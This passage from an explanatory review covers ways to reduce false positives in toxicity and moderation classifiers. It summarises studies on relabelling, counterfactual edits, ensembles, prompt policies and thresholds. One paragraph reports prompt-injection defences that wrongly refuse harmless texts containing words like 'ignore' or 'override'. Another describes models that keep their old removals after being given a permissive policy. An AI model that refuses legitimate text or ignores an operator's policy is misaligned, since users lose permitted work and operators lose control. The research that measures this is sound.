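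For dialect, correcting labels worked better than filtering the data. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way, and in a sample of 50 the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes on average. After retraining, the false positive rate on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% for the best filtering method.

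The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged tweets by African American authors 5.4 percentage points more often than those by white authors, and relabelling reduced the difference to 3.7 points. This suggests that wrong labels caused part of the disparity. The researchers warned against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and can produce toxic text. A safer way to relabel horror posts would be to show annotators the forum and thread each post came from.

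### Edits that change the label

Researchers create a different kind of counterfactual data by changing a text just enough to reverse its label, such as by turning a sexist tweet into a harmless one. They hope that a classifier trained on both versions will learn what makes a text harmful. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that this training can also increase false positives.

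The hate speech experiment compared a BERT model trained on original texts with one trained on an equal mix of originals and edited versions. On tweets mentioning identity groups, the edited data reduced the share of hateful tweets missed from 44% to 24%, but raised the false positive rate from 36% to 43%. For sexism, the miss rate fell from 64% to 33% and the false positive rate rose from 16% to 37%. Some of this could come from a general tendency to flag more, rather than a stronger reaction to group names. A comparison at equal recall would have separated the two.

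This is probably because the editors often changed the group name. If replacing "women" makes a sexist tweet harmless, the model can learn from the pair to associate "women" with sexism, even though most tweets about women are not sexist. On HateCheck, models trained only on this kind of edit had the highest false positive rates. Mixing in other edits, such as adding a negation, lowered the rates. The BERT hate speech model trained on all kinds of edits was an exception to the overall pattern, with a false positive rate of 8% on HateCheck, down from 24%.

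The pair "I will gut you" and "I will hug you" would have the same weakness, since it makes "gut" the deciding word. A developer would also need pairs that keep "gut" and change the victim from a real person to a film character.

### Repairing a classifier from outside

An operator who buys a moderation service usually cannot retrain it. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training a small random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on top of three existing classifiers. It predicts four types of harm from 34 of the classifiers' scores.

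They first trained a baseline version and measured which groups it treated worst. Then they added copies of the training texts with other groups substituted, gave more weight to the badly treated groups, and retrained the forest. To measure the effect, they calculated how much the scores varied among versions of a text that differed only in the group named. This variance fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence, while average precision on the original test set fell by only 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively.

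In one case, the hate score for a request for advice to someone coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The repaired model relied less on two source scores, for attacks on identity and for sensitive topics, that were higher for some groups even when the text was safe. This repair works only if other scores contain the information the model needs. If all three classifiers gave higher scores to posts containing "entrails" and none detected that a post was about a film, the forest would have no better score to rely on.

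### Newer repairs

The strongest recent result on toxicity comes from the last stage of Ravuru and Srivastava's method. After finding patterns that a classifier relied on, they built training groups balanced across those patterns, for example with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments with and without each pattern. They then retrained only the classifier's final layer on these groups.

For BERT, accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier version of the technique, which needed people to label the identities, had reached 70.1%. Because the rest of the network stayed fixed, it must already have contained the information needed for many of the better decisions.

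The gain is limited evidence for the diagnosis, because balancing the data by the ten words most associated with toxicity, all of them insults, also raised BERT's worst-group accuracy, to 64.8%, although the results varied widely between runs. Film reviews were a more useful control, because the tests had found no pattern that the classifier used there. Correcting that classifier for the patterns anyway left accuracy almost unchanged (92.1% before and 91.9% after), as expected if the patterns had not been causing errors.

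Another repair used the same discovered patterns and had the usual trade-off. For each of the eight identities, it was more accurate on non-toxic comments than a version based on the insult words, but less accurate on toxic comments.

Language models have made it easier to write the missing examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) studies the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It keeps the sentence containing a suspect phrase and has a model rewrite the other one to change the label. The phrase then appears with conflicting labels and predicts neither. Guard models also need balanced examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes one retrained guard's false alarms on alarming words to a lack of such words in the harmless training examples.

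Adding harmless examples to the training data can still leave a model with a narrower false association. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested defences that train language models to resist hidden instructions in the documents they read. One defence had been trained partly on harmless security documents marked as safe. In a test of only 61 texts, it wrongly refused 3.3% to 6.7% of harmless texts that used words such as "ignore" or "override" in ordinary contexts, but 45% to 65% of those that also contained security terms. By analogy, a moderation model could learn to accept "gut" in most film reviews and still flag it in reviews that mention a knife.

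### Whether a written policy avoids the need for repair

If a model reads its policy from a prompt, an operator can add detailed rules, such as one allowing horror fiction. This helps, though it may not replace retraining or data changes. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on posts from Bluesky. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, compared with giving only short definitions of the labels.

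Substantial errors remained. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, people judged 2.7% unsafe. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 0.31 and 0.58. Those figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 safe posts and GPT-5.6 about 35, or roughly 1.5% and 3.6%. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 further posts from news outlets, universities and other verified organisations, but such accounts seldom use the language of horror fans.

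Models also differed in how they applied exceptions. When Gemma 4 classified a post as rude and Qwen3.5 classified it as safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 tended to cite the exceptions to it. An operator's clause permitting fictional gore could also affect each model differently. Llama Guard, a specialised guard model, had a much lower F1 score than the general model it was built from (0.14 against 0.44), and it still scored lower when given the full policy.

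Models can also keep following their earlier training when given a new policy. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small models to moderate 500 posts, first without a policy and then with a permissive one that banned only explicit dehumanisation. Of the posts each model had originally removed, Llama-3.1-8B now allowed 50.9% and Mistral-7B 73.4%. Some of the remaining removals may have been correct, because the sample included 150 posts labelled as hate speech. But Llama's average confidence in the decisions it kept was 80%, so indecision alone does not explain them. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of the new policy raised the share Llama allowed to 60.6% but lowered Mistral's to 64.0%.

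Chance and Chang found that added definitions can change a model's explanations more than its decisions. When their prompt defined reclaimed slurs in terms of pride and camaraderie, models began using those words in their explanations. When the models changed their decisions, Gemma 2 mostly corrected mistakes, while Llama 3 and WildChat mostly made new ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave the same answer under different criteria, which is further reason for doubt. One response is to train a model specifically to follow policies. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) used contradictory training examples to teach a nine-billion-parameter model to interpret a policy instead of memorising one. They report that the model matched or beat much larger ones across seven types of harm. Such a model may spare each operator from collecting new data, but its developers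 still had to design training data that prevented memorisation.

### Raising the threshold or exempting a community

An operator can reduce false positives without retraining by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harm. In the invented horror forum example, the classifier flags 40 benign posts and misses 5 threats on the forum, compared with 200 and 40 on the rest of the platform. Suppose a higher threshold cut the false positives to 12 on the forum and 80 elsewhere, but raised the missed threats to 10 and 70.

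| Change | Benign posts flagged | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 45 |
| Higher threshold everywhere | 92 | 80 |
| Higher threshold on the forum only | 212 | 50 |
| No moderation on the forum | 200 | 90 |

Exempting the forum entirely spares 12 more benign posts than raising its threshold, but it misses 40 more threats. Many of those threats would probably target the fans whom the exemption was meant to help. The number of missed threats could be even higher, because people who want to threaten others could move to the exempt forum. A separate threshold is a better compromise if the classifier scores the forum's threats higher than its film talk.

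Writing an exemption for reclaimed language into a policy can also make a model more lenient towards derogatory uses. Chance and Chang's exemption had this effect on ShieldGemma, although it raised the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64.

Meta relaxed enforcement more broadly in January 2025, when it focused automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, while the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged for most problem areas. But a company that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake, even if its classifiers are no better. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018.

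The digital-rights group SMEX objected that Meta was now measuring prevalence under looser rules. Posts that Meta had stopped prohibiting would no longer count as violating content, so material banned under the old rules could have increased even if measured prevalence stayed stable.
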